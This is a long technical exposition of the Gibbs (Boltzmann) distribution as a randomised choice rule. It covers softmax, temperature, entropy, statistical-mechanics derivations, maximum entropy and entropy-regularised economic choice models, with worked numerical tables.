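# The Gibbs (Boltzmann) distribution as a randomised choice rule

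## The formula, its parts and its limits

The Gibbs distribution comes from statistical physics. It gives every possible state of a system a probability that falls exponentially as the state's energy rises. A positive number, the temperature, sets how fast the probability falls. Replacing energy with the negative of payoff turns the formula into a rule for choosing at random, in which better options are chosen more often but every option has some chance. Economists use it to model purchases, psychologists to model judgements in experiments, game theorists to model imperfect play, and engineers to turn a neural network's scores into probabilities.

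Suppose a chooser faces a finite list of options, and each option a has a payoff u(a), a number that is higher the better the option is. The rule is

p(a) = exp(u(a)/T) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(u(b)/T), summed over all options b.

Here exp(x) means e to the power x, with e ≈ 2.718, and T is the temperature. The rule divides each payoff by T, exponentiates the result to get a weight for each option, and then divides the weights by their total, Z, called the partition function. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add to one without changing which options the rule favours.

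In physics the exponent has a minus sign. The probability of a state with energy E is proportional to exp(−E/T), because a body in contact with its surroundings is more likely to be in a given low-energy state than in a given high-energy one, whereas a chooser is more likely to pick an option with a high payoff. Setting u = −E converts one formula into the other. Physics textbooks usually write kT for T, where Boltzmann's constant k converts degrees into units of energy. If temperature is measured in units of energy, k equals 1. Many authors use the inverse temperature β = 1/T, so a large β means that choice is concentrated on the options with the highest payoffs. Economists and game theorists often write λ instead of β and call it precision.

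The formula has different names in different fields. According to the reference entry *Boltzmann, Ludwig*, the physicist published the exponential law in an 1868 paper on thermal equilibrium, which extended James Clerk Maxwell's theory of colliding gas molecules. In a 1902 book, the physicist J. Willard Gibbs assigned probabilities to the states of a whole system rather than a single molecule, though Boltzmann had already done this for an entire gas in 1868, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boltzmann's Work in Statistical Physics* (2004). Economists call the formula multinomial logit, and machine learning researchers call it softmax. *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (Gao and Pavel, 2017) adds "Gibbs map", "logit choice rule" and several other names, and traces the function's first appearance to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce.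 That can be right only for the theory of choice, since Luce's book came out in 1959, about ninety years after Boltzmann's paper.

### A worked example

Take three options, A, B and C, with payoffs 3, 2 and 0. At T = 1 the weights are e³ ≈ 20.09, e² ≈ 7.39 and e⁰ = 1, so Z ≈ 28.47, and dividing by Z gives the middle row below. The other rows repeat the sum at a lower and a higher temperature. (The figures are rounded so that each row adds to one.)

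| Temperature | A (payoff 3) | B (payoff 2) | C (payoff 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 0.422 | 0.346 | 0.232 |

The ranking is the same in every row. Temperature never makes B likelier than A; it only changes by how much A is ahead.

### Odds, shifts and scale

Most of what the rule does follows from one line of algebra. Divide the probability of A by the probability of B. Both have Z underneath, so Z cancels:

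p(A)/p(B) = exp((u(A) − u(B))/T).

The odds of one option over another depend only on the gap between their payoffs divided by the temperature. At T = 1, the odds of A over B are e¹ ≈ 2.72, and the odds of A over C are e³ ≈ 20.1. The temperature is therefore the payoff gap at which the better option is about 2.7 times as likely as the worse one. C does not affect the odds of A over B, so removing it gives A and B probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, still in the ratio 2.72.

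Taking logarithms of the odds formula shows that the payoff gap equals T times the log of the odds. Statisticians call the log of the odds the logit, which is where the economists' name for the rule comes from. With two options, the rule reduces to the logistic function, p(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))/T)), an S-shaped curve that passes through one half where the payoffs are equal and gets steeper as T falls.

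Since only the gaps between payoffs matter, adding the same constant to every payoff leaves the probabilities unchanged. Payoffs of 103, 102 and 100 give the same probabilities as the table above, because the extra 100 multiplies every weight, and therefore Z, by exp(100/T). The zero point of the payoff scale is arbitrary, so C's payoff of 0 does not mean C is worthless, and payoffs can be negative. A physicist could describe the same example as three states with energies 0, 1 and 3.

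The exponential of 1,000 is too large for an ordinary floating-point number, so a naive program fails on payoffs of 1,000, 999 and 997, even though the correct probabilities are again those in the table above. Programmers avoid this by subtracting the largest payoff from all of them before exponentiating, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The largest weight is then exactly 1, so none overflows. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (2019) analyses this method in detail.

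Multiplying the payoffs does change the probabilities. Doubling them to 6, 4 and 0 while keeping T = 1 gives probabilities of 0.879, 0.119 and 0.002, the same as in the row for T = 0.5. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving the temperature because the formula depends only on the ratio u/T. In *The softmax function*, a tutorial for cognitive scientists, Franke and Degen prove the general version and warn that a model that leaves both the payoffs and the temperature free to vary has one free parameter too many. It follows that a temperature means little until one knows the units of the payoffs. Franke and Degen also show that going from T = 1 to T = 0.5 squares the odds, so A's odds over B rise from 2.72 to 7.39, and its odds over C from about 20 to about 403.

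### Cold and hot limits

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(u(a)/T) gives a form that is handier for limits:

p(a) = 1 / Σ exp((u(b) − u(a))/T), summed over all options b.

As T shrinks towards zero, p(a) goes to zero if some option b beats a, because u(b) − u(a) is positive and the corresponding term grows without bound. If nothing beats a, the terms for worse options vanish, while a and any options tied with it each contribute exp(0) = 1. A single best option therefore ends up with probability 1, and if s options tie for best, each ends up with 1/s. For example, payoffs of 3, 3 and 0 lead to probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

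The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would require division by zero. "Temperature zero" is shorthand for the limit as T falls to 0, or for picking the best option.

The rule almost always picks the best option only when the temperature is small relative to the gap between the best payoff and the runner-up's. At T = 0.1 the odds of A over B are e¹⁰, about 22,000 to one. If B's payoff were 2.99 instead of 2, the odds at the same temperature would be only about 1.1 to one. Gao and Pavel state the cold limit with the proviso that the payoffs must not lie too close together. Strictly, the limit holds for any gap, however small, but a smaller gap requires a lower temperature.

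Now let T grow. Every exponent goes to zero, every term in the sum goes to 1, and with n options each probability goes to 1/n. An exercise in Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of a machine learning textbook, gives the way there as well. For large T, the probability of an option is roughly

1/n + (u(a) − average payoff)/(nT).

At T = 5 this approximation predicts 0.422, 0.356 and 0.222 for the running example, against true values of 0.422, 0.346 and 0.232. The rule is nearly linear at high temperatures, so an option gains or loses probability in proportion to how far its payoff is above or below the average.

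At any temperature between these extremes, every option, even a terrible one, has some probability of being chosen. Franke and Degen point out that the formula also works with a negative temperature, which favours the worst options, though most uses exclude negative temperatures.

### Entropy and KL divergence

As the temperature rises, the distribution spreads out. Entropy puts a number on the spread:

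H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a),

where log is the natural logarithm and an option with probability zero contributes nothing. The quantity −log p(a) measures how surprising it is to see option a come up. It is zero for a certainty and large for a rarity, and entropy is its average. So entropy is zero when one option is certain, and reaches its maximum, log n, when all n options are equally likely. For three options the maximum is log 3 ≈ 1.099. In the running example the entropy is 0.380 at T = 0.5, 0.714 at T = 1 and 1.070 at T = 5.

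The word "entropy" is older than this formula. Landsman (2026), in *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy*, traces it to the German physicist Rudolf Clausius, who introduced it in 1865 for a quantity he defined through heat and temperature. Clausius took it from the Greek for "transformation" and deliberately made it resemble "energy". The American mathematician Claude Shannon later used the same word for the average surprise of a source of messages.

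A related quantity compares two distributions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of p from a reference distribution q is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)).

KL divergence is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. The reference q can stand for a habit or default, giving the probabilities with which the chooser would pick each option if payoffs played no part. KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The T = 1 row of the table diverges from the T = 5 row by 0.221, and the divergence in the other direction is 0.320.

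When the reference q is an even split over n options, KL(p‖q) = log n − H(p), so higher entropy means p is closer to an even split in KL divergence. Landsman treats Shannon's entropy as a special case of the KL divergence, with a uniform reference. The distinction between entropy and KL divergence matters for choice because "all options equally likely" depends on how one divides the world into options, and a default need not be even.

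### Why it is called softmax

The name "softmax" is misleading, because the rule is a softened arg max, not a softened maximum. The maximum of 3, 2 and 0 is the number 3. The arg max is the option with that value, here A, or (1, 0, 0) as a list of probabilities. At T = 1 the rule gives (0.705, 0.260, 0.035), with some of the probability on the other two options.

The name "softmax" comes from Bridle's *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*. Bridle used the exponential formula to make a network's outputs positive and add to one, so that they could be treated as probabilities. He described it as a differentiable version of "winner-take-all", the operation that gives everything to the largest value. The winner-take-all output jumps when another value overtakes the largest and is flat everywhere else, so a training method that works by small adjustments can't use it to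 tell which adjustments would help.

There is also a smooth version of the maximum itself, and it is hidden in the partition function. Take the logarithm of Z and multiply by T:

T log Z = T log Σ exp(u(a)/T).

The log-sum-exp, T log Z, approximates the highest payoff, m, when T is small. Z is a sum of n terms, the largest of which is exp(m/T), so it lies between exp(m/T) and n·exp(m/T). Taking logs and multiplying by T puts the log-sum-exp between m and m + T log n. In the running example, where the highest payoff is 3, it is 3.065 at T = 0.5 and 3.349 at T = 1, but at T = 5 it is 7.309, a poor approximation.

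Some writers on optimisation also call this quantity "softmax", so a reader has to check whether the word refers to a single number or a list of probabilities. The two are closely related, because the derivative of T log Z with respect to the payoff of option a is p(a). If B's payoff rises by 0.01 at T = 1, the log-sum-exp rises by about 0.0026, which is 0.01 times B's probability.

### Why exponential weights?

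Many other rules also favour better options. Choosing in proportion to payoff gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Adding 1 to every payoff changes these to 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, so this rule needs a payoff scale with a meaningful zero. It also needs payoffs that are never negative. Bridle recommends it where the inputs are sure to be positive, as likelihoods are. Another simple rule takes the best option most of the time and otherwise picks at random from the whole list. With a random pick three times in ten, A gets 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, so B is no more likely to be chosen than C, even though B's payoff is 2 and C's is 0.

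Dive into Deep Learning justifies the exponential by noting that it turns addition into multiplication. As a result, adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the errors used to train a network have a simple formula. These are good reasons for an engineer to use the rule, but they are no reason to expect a person or a molecule to follow it.

Franke and Degen separate models that only have to predict well from models whose inner workings are meant to be interpreted. A network that learns its own scores is of the first kind, and there the exponential form restricts little, because it can fit any set of probabilities without zeros. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, setting each payoff to T times the log of its probability makes the formula return those numbers. So if the payoffs can take any value, one table of choice frequencies cannot contradict the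 rule. Observed choices can contradict the rule once the payoffs are fixed independently, for example as sums of money or measured energies, or once the same payoffs have to account for choices from several different lists of options.

The assumption that the odds grow exponentially with the payoff gap needs a defence, because many other rules would also favour the better option. It has four well-known derivations, which start from heat exchange, a trade-off between payoff and entropy, noise in the chooser's valuations, and axioms about choice probabilities. The oldest concerns a small body that exchanges heat with a much larger one.

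## What temperature means in statistical mechanics

A small body, the system, is in contact with a much larger one, the heat bath. For example, the system could be a single molecule in a sealed flask of gas, with the rest of the gas as its bath. The two can exchange energy, but none enters or leaves the flask, so their total energy E is fixed. We want to find the probability that the system is in a particular state i, with energy E_i.

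The only assumption about probability is that every joint state of system and bath with total energy E is equally likely, where a joint state is a full description of both. If the system is in state i, the bath must hold the remaining energy, E − E_i, and can be in any of its states with that energy. The probability of state i is therefore proportional to the number of such bath states. A high-energy state is less likely because it leaves the bath with less energy, and so with fewer possible states, not because the system itself tends toward low energy.

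### Seven molecules

Boltzmann used an example in 1877 that is small enough to count by hand. In Sharp and Matschinsky's (2015) *Translation of Ludwig Boltzmann's Paper*, seven molecules share seven equal units of energy, and each molecule holds a whole number of units. We can treat one molecule as the system and the other six as its bath. If the one molecule holds no energy, the other six can share the seven units in 792 ways, and if it holds one unit, they can share the remaining six in 462 ways.

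| Units held by the molecule | Arrangements of the other six | Probability | Ratio to the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 792 | 0.462 | |
| 1 | 462 | 0.269 | 0.583 |
| 2 | 252 | 0.147 | 0.545 |
| 3 | 126 | 0.073 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 56 | 0.033 | 0.444 |
| 5 | 21 | 0.012 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.003 | 0.286 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.167 |

An exponential law would have the same ratio at every step. These ratios fall because six molecules are too small a heat bath: each unit of energy the seventh gains is a large part of their total. With 700 molecules sharing 700 units, the first ratio is 0.5007 and the fourth is 0.4996, so each extra unit of energy very nearly halves the probability. Setting exp(−1/T) equal to one half gives T = 1/log 2, about 1.44 units of energy.

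### Where 1/T comes from

The general argument works the same way. Let Ω(E − E_i) be the number of bath states with energy E − E_i, and let S = log Ω be the bath's entropy, in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1. This agrees with the entropy H of the previous section, since H for Ω equally likely states is log Ω. The probability of state i is then proportional to exp(S(E − E_i)).

The system's energy is a tiny part of the total, so a straight line approximates S well over the range that matters:

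S(E − E_i) ≈ S(E) − E_i × (dS/dE).

The first term is the same for every state of the system, so it is absorbed into the partition function. Writing 1/T for the slope dS/dE then gives p_i ∝ exp(−E_i/T). The approximation must be applied to the logarithm of the number of bath states, because each unit of energy taken from the bath divides that number by a nearly constant factor and so subtracts a nearly constant amount from its logarithm.

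Gao, Gallicchio and Roitberg (2019) go through these steps in *The Generalized Boltzmann Distribution is the Only Distribution...*, and note that the straight-line approximation becomes exact for an infinite bath at constant temperature. For a finite bath the next term is −E_i²/(2CT²), where C is the bath's heat capacity, the energy needed to warm it by one unit of temperature. With only six molecules, C is small, so the ratios in the table fall. The derivation also needs the contact between system and bath to be weak, so that its energy is negligible and one can count the states of each separately.

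Temperature is a property of the bath. The inverse of temperature is the rate at which the log of the number of bath states rises with the bath's energy. In a cold bath, one more unit of energy multiplies the number of states by a large factor, so a system state that takes a unit from the bath is much less probable. In a hot bath, the same unit makes little difference. In the lecture notes *Variational Modelling*, Peletier (2014) calls temperature an exchange rate between energy and probability.

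The same slope explains why heat flows from hot to cold. When two large bodies touch, moving a unit of energy from the hot one to the cold one reduces the hot body's number of states by a smaller factor than it increases the cold body's. Nearly all the joint states therefore lie in that direction, and heat flows until the two slopes, and so the two temperatures, are equal.

### Two levels, and several states at one energy

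Suppose a molecule has two states whose energies differ by 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This gap equals Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) times 300 kelvin, which is roughly room temperature. At 300 K the lower and upper states have weights 1 and e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368, so the molecule is in the upper state with probability 0.368/1.368 ≈ 0.269.

Now suppose three different states share the upper energy, which physicists call degeneracy. Each has weight 0.368, so the upper level has a total weight of 1.104, compared with 1 for the lower level.

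| Temperature | Upper level, one state | Upper level, three states | Each of the three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 K | 0.119 | 0.289 | 0.096 |
| 300 K | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.175 |
| 1,500 K | 0.450 | 0.711 | 0.237 |

At 300 K the molecule is more likely than not to have the higher energy, even though each upper state is much less likely than the lower one. A level with g states at energy E has weight g·exp(−E/T) = exp(−(E − T log g)/T), so it behaves like one state with energy E − T log g, which is the level's free energy. The two levels are equally likely at about 273 K. Above that, the higher level is more likely because its extra states outweigh its higher energy. As the temperature rises, the probability of the higher energy approaches one half in the first column and three quarters in the second.

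The probabilities therefore depend on what counts as a separate state. In physics, mechanics determines this. A list of options can also contain several entries that amount to the same thing, and multiplying by g is then a well-known problem.

### Boltzmann, Gibbs and Jaynes

Boltzmann's 1877 paper replaced the colliding molecules of his 1868 derivation with counting. He imagined drawing seven slips, one for each molecule, from an urn holding the numbers 0 to 7 in equal supply, and keeping the set only if it added up to seven. The 1,716 ordered sets that pass fall into 15 patterns. Only one ordered set gives every molecule one unit of energy. The most common pattern, with 420 ordered sets, has three molecules at zero, two at one unit, one at two and one at three. Boltzmann then let the number of molecules grow, looked for the pattern with the most arrangements at a fixed total energy, and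 found that the number of molecules falls by a constant factor from each energy to the next. Sharp and Matschinsky stress that this assumes only that the molecules can exchange kinetic energy, by whatever mechanism.

Counting arrangements also explains the formula for entropy. Chafaï (2014) shows in *From Boltzmann to Random Matrices and Beyond* that if n molecules are spread over the states in proportions p, the number of arrangements grows like exp(n·H(p)), where H(p) is the entropy of the proportions. A thousand molecules in the proportions 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, which have entropy 0.714, have about e⁷¹⁴ arrangements, to leading order. The best-known formula linking entropy to counting, S = k log W, is on Boltzmann's tombstone, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he never wrote it down.

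In 1902, Gibbs studied ensembles, which are imagined collections of copies of a whole system. He called an ensemble canonical when the log of the probability is a linear function of the energy, and he called the number that divides the energy its modulus. He chose this case for its simplicity, since when a system consists of parts with separate energies, the law for each part has the same form as the law for the whole. He also showed that two canonical ensembles with the same modulus stay very nearly in equilibrium when weak forces are added between them, and that ensembles with different moduli do not. The modulus thus behaves as temperature does when two bodies touch.

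The physicist Edwin Jaynes gave the formula another meaning in 1957. If one knows only a system's possible states and its average energy, many distributions fit. Jaynes proposed taking the one with the highest entropy, since any other would assume information that one does not have. This means maximising H(p) subject to the constraints that the probabilities add to one and that the average energy equals the known value. Setting the derivative with respect to p_i to zero gives −1 − log p_i − βE_i + α = 0, where α and β are the multipliers that enforce the constraints, so p_i ∝ exp(−βE_i). The known average energy determines β.

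Many probability distributions over states with energies 0, 1 and 3 have an average energy of 0.365. Probabilities of 0.635, 0.365 and 0 give an entropy of 0.656, while 0.878, 0 and 0.122 give 0.370. The distribution with the highest entropy, 0.714, is the Gibbs distribution at T = 1, with probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. Finding it this way doesn't involve a heat bath. SFI Press' *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* describes the result as an interpretation of statistical mechanics in non-physical terms, as statistical inference.

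One objection is that ignorance does not determine which cases to treat as equally probable. In Boltzmann's own paper, equal numbers of slips for equal intervals of kinetic energy gave the right law for disks moving in a plane but the wrong one for spheres moving in space. To correct it, he had to write the three components of velocity on the slips. Someone who knows nothing about the molecules has no reason to prefer one set of slips to the other, yet they lead to different laws. Giffin (2008), in *Maximum Entropy*, reports a similar complaint against Laplace, who assigned equal probabilities to cases about which one is equally undecided without making clear whether symmetry or mere indecision justified it.

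Jaynes replied that listing the states correctly is physics, and only what comes after is inference. That answers the charge of ambiguity, but it means giving up on deriving the law from ignorance alone. A second complaint is that a gas need not behave as anyone's best guess predicts. Jaynes accepted this as well, holding that the distribution is the best estimate the information allows, whether or not experiment confirms it. This reply is consistent but doesn't explain why the estimates succeed. The heat-bath argument explains it better because it ties the estimates to the counting of real states. The two derivations are closer than the dispute suggests, since Gao and colleagues point to a proof that maximising entropy for the system and bath together, as one isolated whole, gives the heat-bath result.

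Their own theorem establishes that the entropy Clausius defined through heat and temperature equals the entropy −Σ p log p (up to a factor of Boltzmann's constant) only when the probabilities follow the Gibbs distribution or its extension to systems that also exchange volume or particles. A short version of the argument holds the energies fixed, so that heat is Σ E_i dp_i, the change in average energy as the probabilities shift. If this equals T times the change in −Σ p log p, then E_i + T log p_i must be the same for every state, which gives the Gibbs distribution. One can compute −Σ p log p for any list of probabilities, including a shopper's choice probabilities, but it has this connection with heat only for a body in equilibrium.

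### Systems that do not interact

Gibbs chose the canonical form partly because it makes the separate parts of a system statistically independent. Sandomirskiy and Tamuz (2025) prove in *A Foundation of the Boltzmann Distribution* that, under stated conditions, it is the only form with this property.

A system can be described by the share of its states at each energy. Suppose a rule turns these shares into the probability of finding the system at each energy, and that it meets two conditions. First, an energy gets a positive probability exactly when the system has states there. Second, if two systems do not interact, so that their energies add, applying the rule to the combined system gives the same answer as applying it to each one and treating the results as independent. The only rules that meet both conditions multiply each share by exp(−βE), for some constant β, and rescale so that the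 probabilities sum to one, an operation mathematicians call tilting.

A system with half its states at energy 0 and half at energy 1 shows what the second condition rules out. Tilting with β = log 2 halves the weight for each unit of energy and gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Two such systems together have a quarter of their joint states at energy 0, half at 1 and a quarter at 2. Tilting these gives 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, the same as for two independent systems with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Dividing each share by 1 + E instead also gives 2/3 and 1/3 for one system, but it gives 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7 for the pair, so two unrelated systems become correlated.

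The theorem proves, rather than assumes, that a rule reweights each energy by a fixed factor. A rule cannot treat every system in its own way, because one system can split into independent parts in more than one way. A system with one state at each energy from 0 to 5 is equivalent to a pair with energies {0, 1} and {0, 2, 4}, and also to a pair with energies {0, 1, 2} and {0, 3}. The rule has to give the same answer for both pairs, which ties its treatment of each part to its treatment of the others. Sandomirskiy and Tamuz show that there are enough of these constraints for the rule's result on any single system with at least two energies to fix β for all systems.

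The theorem covers systems with finitely many energies that are all non-negative integers, all integers, or all rational numbers. If energies can be any real number, there are exceptions, in which a discontinuous function π(E) that satisfies π(x + y) = π(x) + π(y) replaces βE. One such function sends 1 to 1 and √2 to 5, so it leaves 1.414 unchanged but treats √2, which is only about 0.0002 larger, as if it were 5. Proving that these functions exist requires some form of the axiom of choice, and nobody can write down their values for every real number. The exceptions disappear if we require that small changes in the system cause only small changes in the probabilities.

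Neither a bath nor equally likely states come into the proof, nor does entropy, so it supports the exponential form independently of the other arguments. It says less about temperature, however. β is simply the constant that all the systems share, and it may be zero or negative. (Choice theory has an analogous theorem, with unrelated decisions in place of uncoupled systems.)

### Infinite systems and negative temperatures

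Infinite systems whose parts interact raise a different problem. Physicists often model a magnet as an endless grid of atoms, each pointing up or down, in which neighbours have a lower energy if they agree. The grid's total energy is infinite, so exp(−E/T) makes no sense for the grid as a whole. In the 1960s the mathematicians Roland Dobrushin, Oscar Lanford and David Ruelle got round this by applying the formula to finite patches of the grid. A probability law for the infinite system is a Gibbs measure if, for every finite patch, the probabilities inside follow the ordinary Gibbs distribution when everything outside is held fixed, with an energy that includes the interactions across the patch's edge.

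The patch can be a single atom. On a square grid, suppose each pair of neighbours has energy −1 when they point the same way and +1 when they point opposite ways, and T = 2. An atom with four up neighbours has energy −4 if it points up and +4 if it points down, so the odds that it points up are e⁴, about 55 to one. With three neighbours up and one down the odds are e², about 7.4 to one, and with two up and two down they are even.

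A finite system has exactly one Gibbs distribution at a given temperature, but an infinite one can have several, called Gibbs measures. Below a critical temperature, about 2.27 in these units, the infinite grid has one in which most atoms point up and another in which most point down. Both give the Gibbs probabilities for any finite patch once the atoms around it are fixed, so the energies and the temperature no longer determine the probabilities for the whole grid.

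Temperature can be negative because 1/T is defined as the slope of entropy against energy. The slope is normally positive because more energy means more possible arrangements, which holds for a gas, where a molecule can always move faster. In a system of 100 atoms that can each hold either no energy or one unit, 25 units can be distributed in about 2.4 × 10²³ ways, and a 26th unit multiplies that number by 2.9. The number of ways peaks at 50 units. At 75 units, adding one more multiplies it by 0.33, because few atoms are left to excite. Entropy then falls as energy rises, so the slope is negative, and T is about −0.9 units.

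In this state the atoms are more likely to be excited than not. A body at negative temperature is hotter than any body at positive temperature, since it gains arrangements by losing energy and so passes energy to any positive-temperature body it touches. The scale makes more sense in terms of β, which falls smoothly through zero as energy increases, while T rises to infinity and then jumps to minus infinity. Negative temperatures require an upper limit on the system's energy. Without one, the weights exp(−E/T) would grow without bound as E rose, and their sum would be infinite.

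### What a chooser lacks

The heat-bath derivation relies on energy being conserved. A high-energy state is unlikely only because the bath has lost the energy the system gained, which leaves the bath with fewer available states. Payoff is not conserved in this way. Someone who picks an option worth 3 instead of one worth 2 does not take the extra unit from a reservoir, so no reservoir's number of available states changes.

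A physicist can measure a reservoir's temperature with a thermometer before looking at the system, and every system in contact with that reservoir has the same temperature. A choice rule has no reservoir, so T describes nothing outside the chooser. Its value usually comes from fitting the rule to the choices.

A choice problem also lacks thermal equilibrium. The physical probabilities describe a system that has been in contact with its heat bath long enough for the starting state not to matter, and that visits its states repeatedly. A person may face a decision only once, or may remember what happened the last time.

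These losses weaken Jaynes's argument less than the others, because it needs only a list of states and a known average. A physicist can measure the average energy of an existing body. But a chooser's average payoff depends on how she chooses, so it cannot be taken as given when deriving her choice probabilities.

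## Choosing to maximise expected payoff plus entropy

Instead of taking the average payoff as given, we can let the chooser pick her whole distribution over the options. Suppose she values payoff and also, for some reason, values spreading her choices out. She looks for the probabilities p that make

J(p) = Σ p(a)u(a) + T·H(p)

as large as possible. The sum is her expected payoff, H(p) is the entropy of her choices, and T is the amount of payoff she would give up for one more unit of entropy. At every positive T, the solution is the softmax rule with temperature T.

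### The proof

Write p* for the softmax probabilities, so p*(a) = exp(u(a)/T)/Z. Taking logs and rearranging gives u(a) = T log p*(a) + T log Z. Substituting this for the payoffs in J gives

J(p) = T log Z − T Σ p(a) log(p(a)/p*(a)) = T log Z − T·KL(p‖p*).

The first term does not depend on p. The KL divergence is zero when p = p* and positive otherwise, so p* is the only maximiser, and the highest value of J is T log Z, the log-sum-exp. (KL cannot be negative because log x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Applying this to x = p*(a)/p(a) and averaging over p gives −KL ≤ 0.)

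Huang and Kannan (2012), in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*, prove the result in its physical form, where the Gibbs distribution minimises the free energy (average energy minus T times entropy). Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion*, mention that the result is sometimes called the Gibbs variational principle.

For payoffs of 3, 2 and 0 at T = 1, log Z is 3.349, and no distribution can score higher:

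| Probabilities of A, B and C | Expected payoff | Entropy | Sum | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.705, 0.260, 0.035 (softmax) | 2.635 | 0.714 | 3.349 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.349 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.639 | 3.239 | 0.110 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.667 | 1.099 | 2.765 | 0.584 |

The last column is the KL divergence of each row from the softmax row.

At the optimum, an option's payoff plus T times its surprise, −log p(a), is the same for every option. Here the sum is 3 + 0.349 for A, 2 + 1.349 for B and 0 + 3.349 for C, so moving a little probability from one option to another gains nothing. An option's surprise grows without limit as its probability goes to zero, so giving even a very bad option a tiny probability is better than giving it none. The softmax rule therefore never drops an option.

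### What follows from the proof

The derivative of the log-sum-exp with respect to an option's payoff is that option's probability, because the log-sum-exp is the maximum of J. Raising u(a) by a small amount raises J by p(a) times that amount if the chooser keeps her probabilities fixed. Adjusting them adds only a second-order gain, since they were already optimal.

The probability of option a changes at a rate of p(a)(1 − p(a))/T as its own payoff rises, and at −p(a)p(b)/T as the payoff of another option b rises. If B's payoff rises by 0.01 at T = 1, B gains 0.0019 of probability, nearly all of it from A. Akbaş and colleagues use these rates to show that if no payoff changes by more than d, the absolute changes in the probabilities add up to at most d/T. If two options are worth 3 and 2.99 and the values then swap, someone who always takes the best option switches completely, whereas at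 T = 1 the total change in the probabilities is just under 0.01.

Expected payoff falls as T rises, at a rate equal to the variance of the payoff divided by T². In the example, the expected payoff is 2.875 at T = 0.5, 2.635 at T = 1 and 1.959 at T = 5. The variance at T = 1 is 0.442, so raising T to 1.1 should lower the expected payoff by about 0.044. The actual decrease is 0.043.

Always taking the best option, worth m, scores m on J because its entropy is zero. The softmax distribution maximises J, so it scores at least m. Its expected payoff is therefore at least m − T·H(p), which means it falls short of m by at most T·H(p), and so by at most T log n. With three options at T = 1, this bound is 1.099 and the loss is 0.365. The loss can be much larger when there are many options. If one option is 10 units better than each of a million others, then at T = 1 it is about 22,000 times as likely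 to be chosen as any particular rival, but there are so many rivals that the rule chooses it only 2% of the time. The expected loss is 9.8, against a bound of 13.8.

### An entropy floor or a payoff target

Two constrained problems have the same solution. In one, the chooser maximises expected payoff while keeping her entropy at or above some floor. In the other, she maximises entropy while earning at least some target payoff, which is Jaynes's problem with payoff in place of energy. Foley (2019), in *Entropy-constrained behavior and the endowment effect*, links the payoff target to satisficing, the idea that people look for something good enough rather than the best. With the entropy floor, the multiplier on the constraint is T, the expected payoff given up per extra unit of entropy. With the payoff target, it is 1/T, the entropy given up per extra unit of expected payoff. In the example,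 T = 1 when the floor is 0.714, and raising the floor by 0.001 lowers expected payoff by 0.001. When the floor is 1.070, T = 5, and the same increase lowers expected payoff by 0.005.

The three formulations agree on any single problem but disagree about what happens when the problem changes. Double the payoffs to 6, 4 and 0:

| What stays fixed | A | B | C | New temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
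| Temperature, 1 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 1 |
| Entropy floor, 0.714 | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 | 2 |
| Payoff target, 2.635 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | infinite |

If the temperature is fixed, raising the stakes shifts probability towards the higher-paying options. If the entropy floor is fixed, the choice probabilities don't change. If the payoff target is fixed, an even split is enough once the stakes are raised, because it earns 3.333 and so meets the target. An experiment can therefore distinguish the formulations by raising the stakes, but not from one set of choices.

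Foley (2020), in *Information theory and behavior*, bases a theory of trade on the entropy floor. He argues that entropy cannot be arbitrarily low because natural systems, outside extremes such as absolute zero, behave as smoothly as their constraints allow. He calls T the behavior temperature. Suppose two people both value a mug at $5, and T is $0.50 for both. At a price of $5.50, each would buy with probability 0.269 and sell with probability 0.731, so the chance that the first buys and the second sells is 0.197. Two payoff maximisers with the same valuation would have nothing to gain from trading. Foley shows that this chance, integrated over all prices, equals T. If the price is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $10, the first person buys from the second in one offer out of twenty. Foley offers this as an explanation of "noise trading", the buying and selling in asset markets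 that differences in valuation don't explain.

If the two temperatures differ, the trader with the higher one loses money, because she buys too often at high prices and sells too often at low ones. Weighting each trade by how far its price is from $5 gives a transfer of π²/6 × (T_hi² − T_lo²). With temperatures of $1 and $0.50 and the same spread of prices, she loses about 12 cents per offer. Foley instead puts the transfer at (T_hi − T_lo) log 2, the area between the two response curves on one side of the common value. That area adds up frequencies, so it measures how much more often she makes mistakes, not how much money she loses by them. Foley is right about the direction of the transfer, and his example of experienced bond traders profiting from less experienced customers fits either formula.

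Foley also uses the theory to question the endowment effect, the finding that people who have just received a mug ask more for it than others will pay. Perhaps people name a price at which they would trade nine times out of ten. If a buyer and a seller both value the mug at $5 and T = $0.50, the buyer names $3.90 and the seller $6.10. This explanation needs only one extra parameter, whereas loss aversion needs new ones for each situation, but it depends entirely on the 90% threshold, for which Foley has no independent evidence. At a threshold of 50%, the gap disappears.

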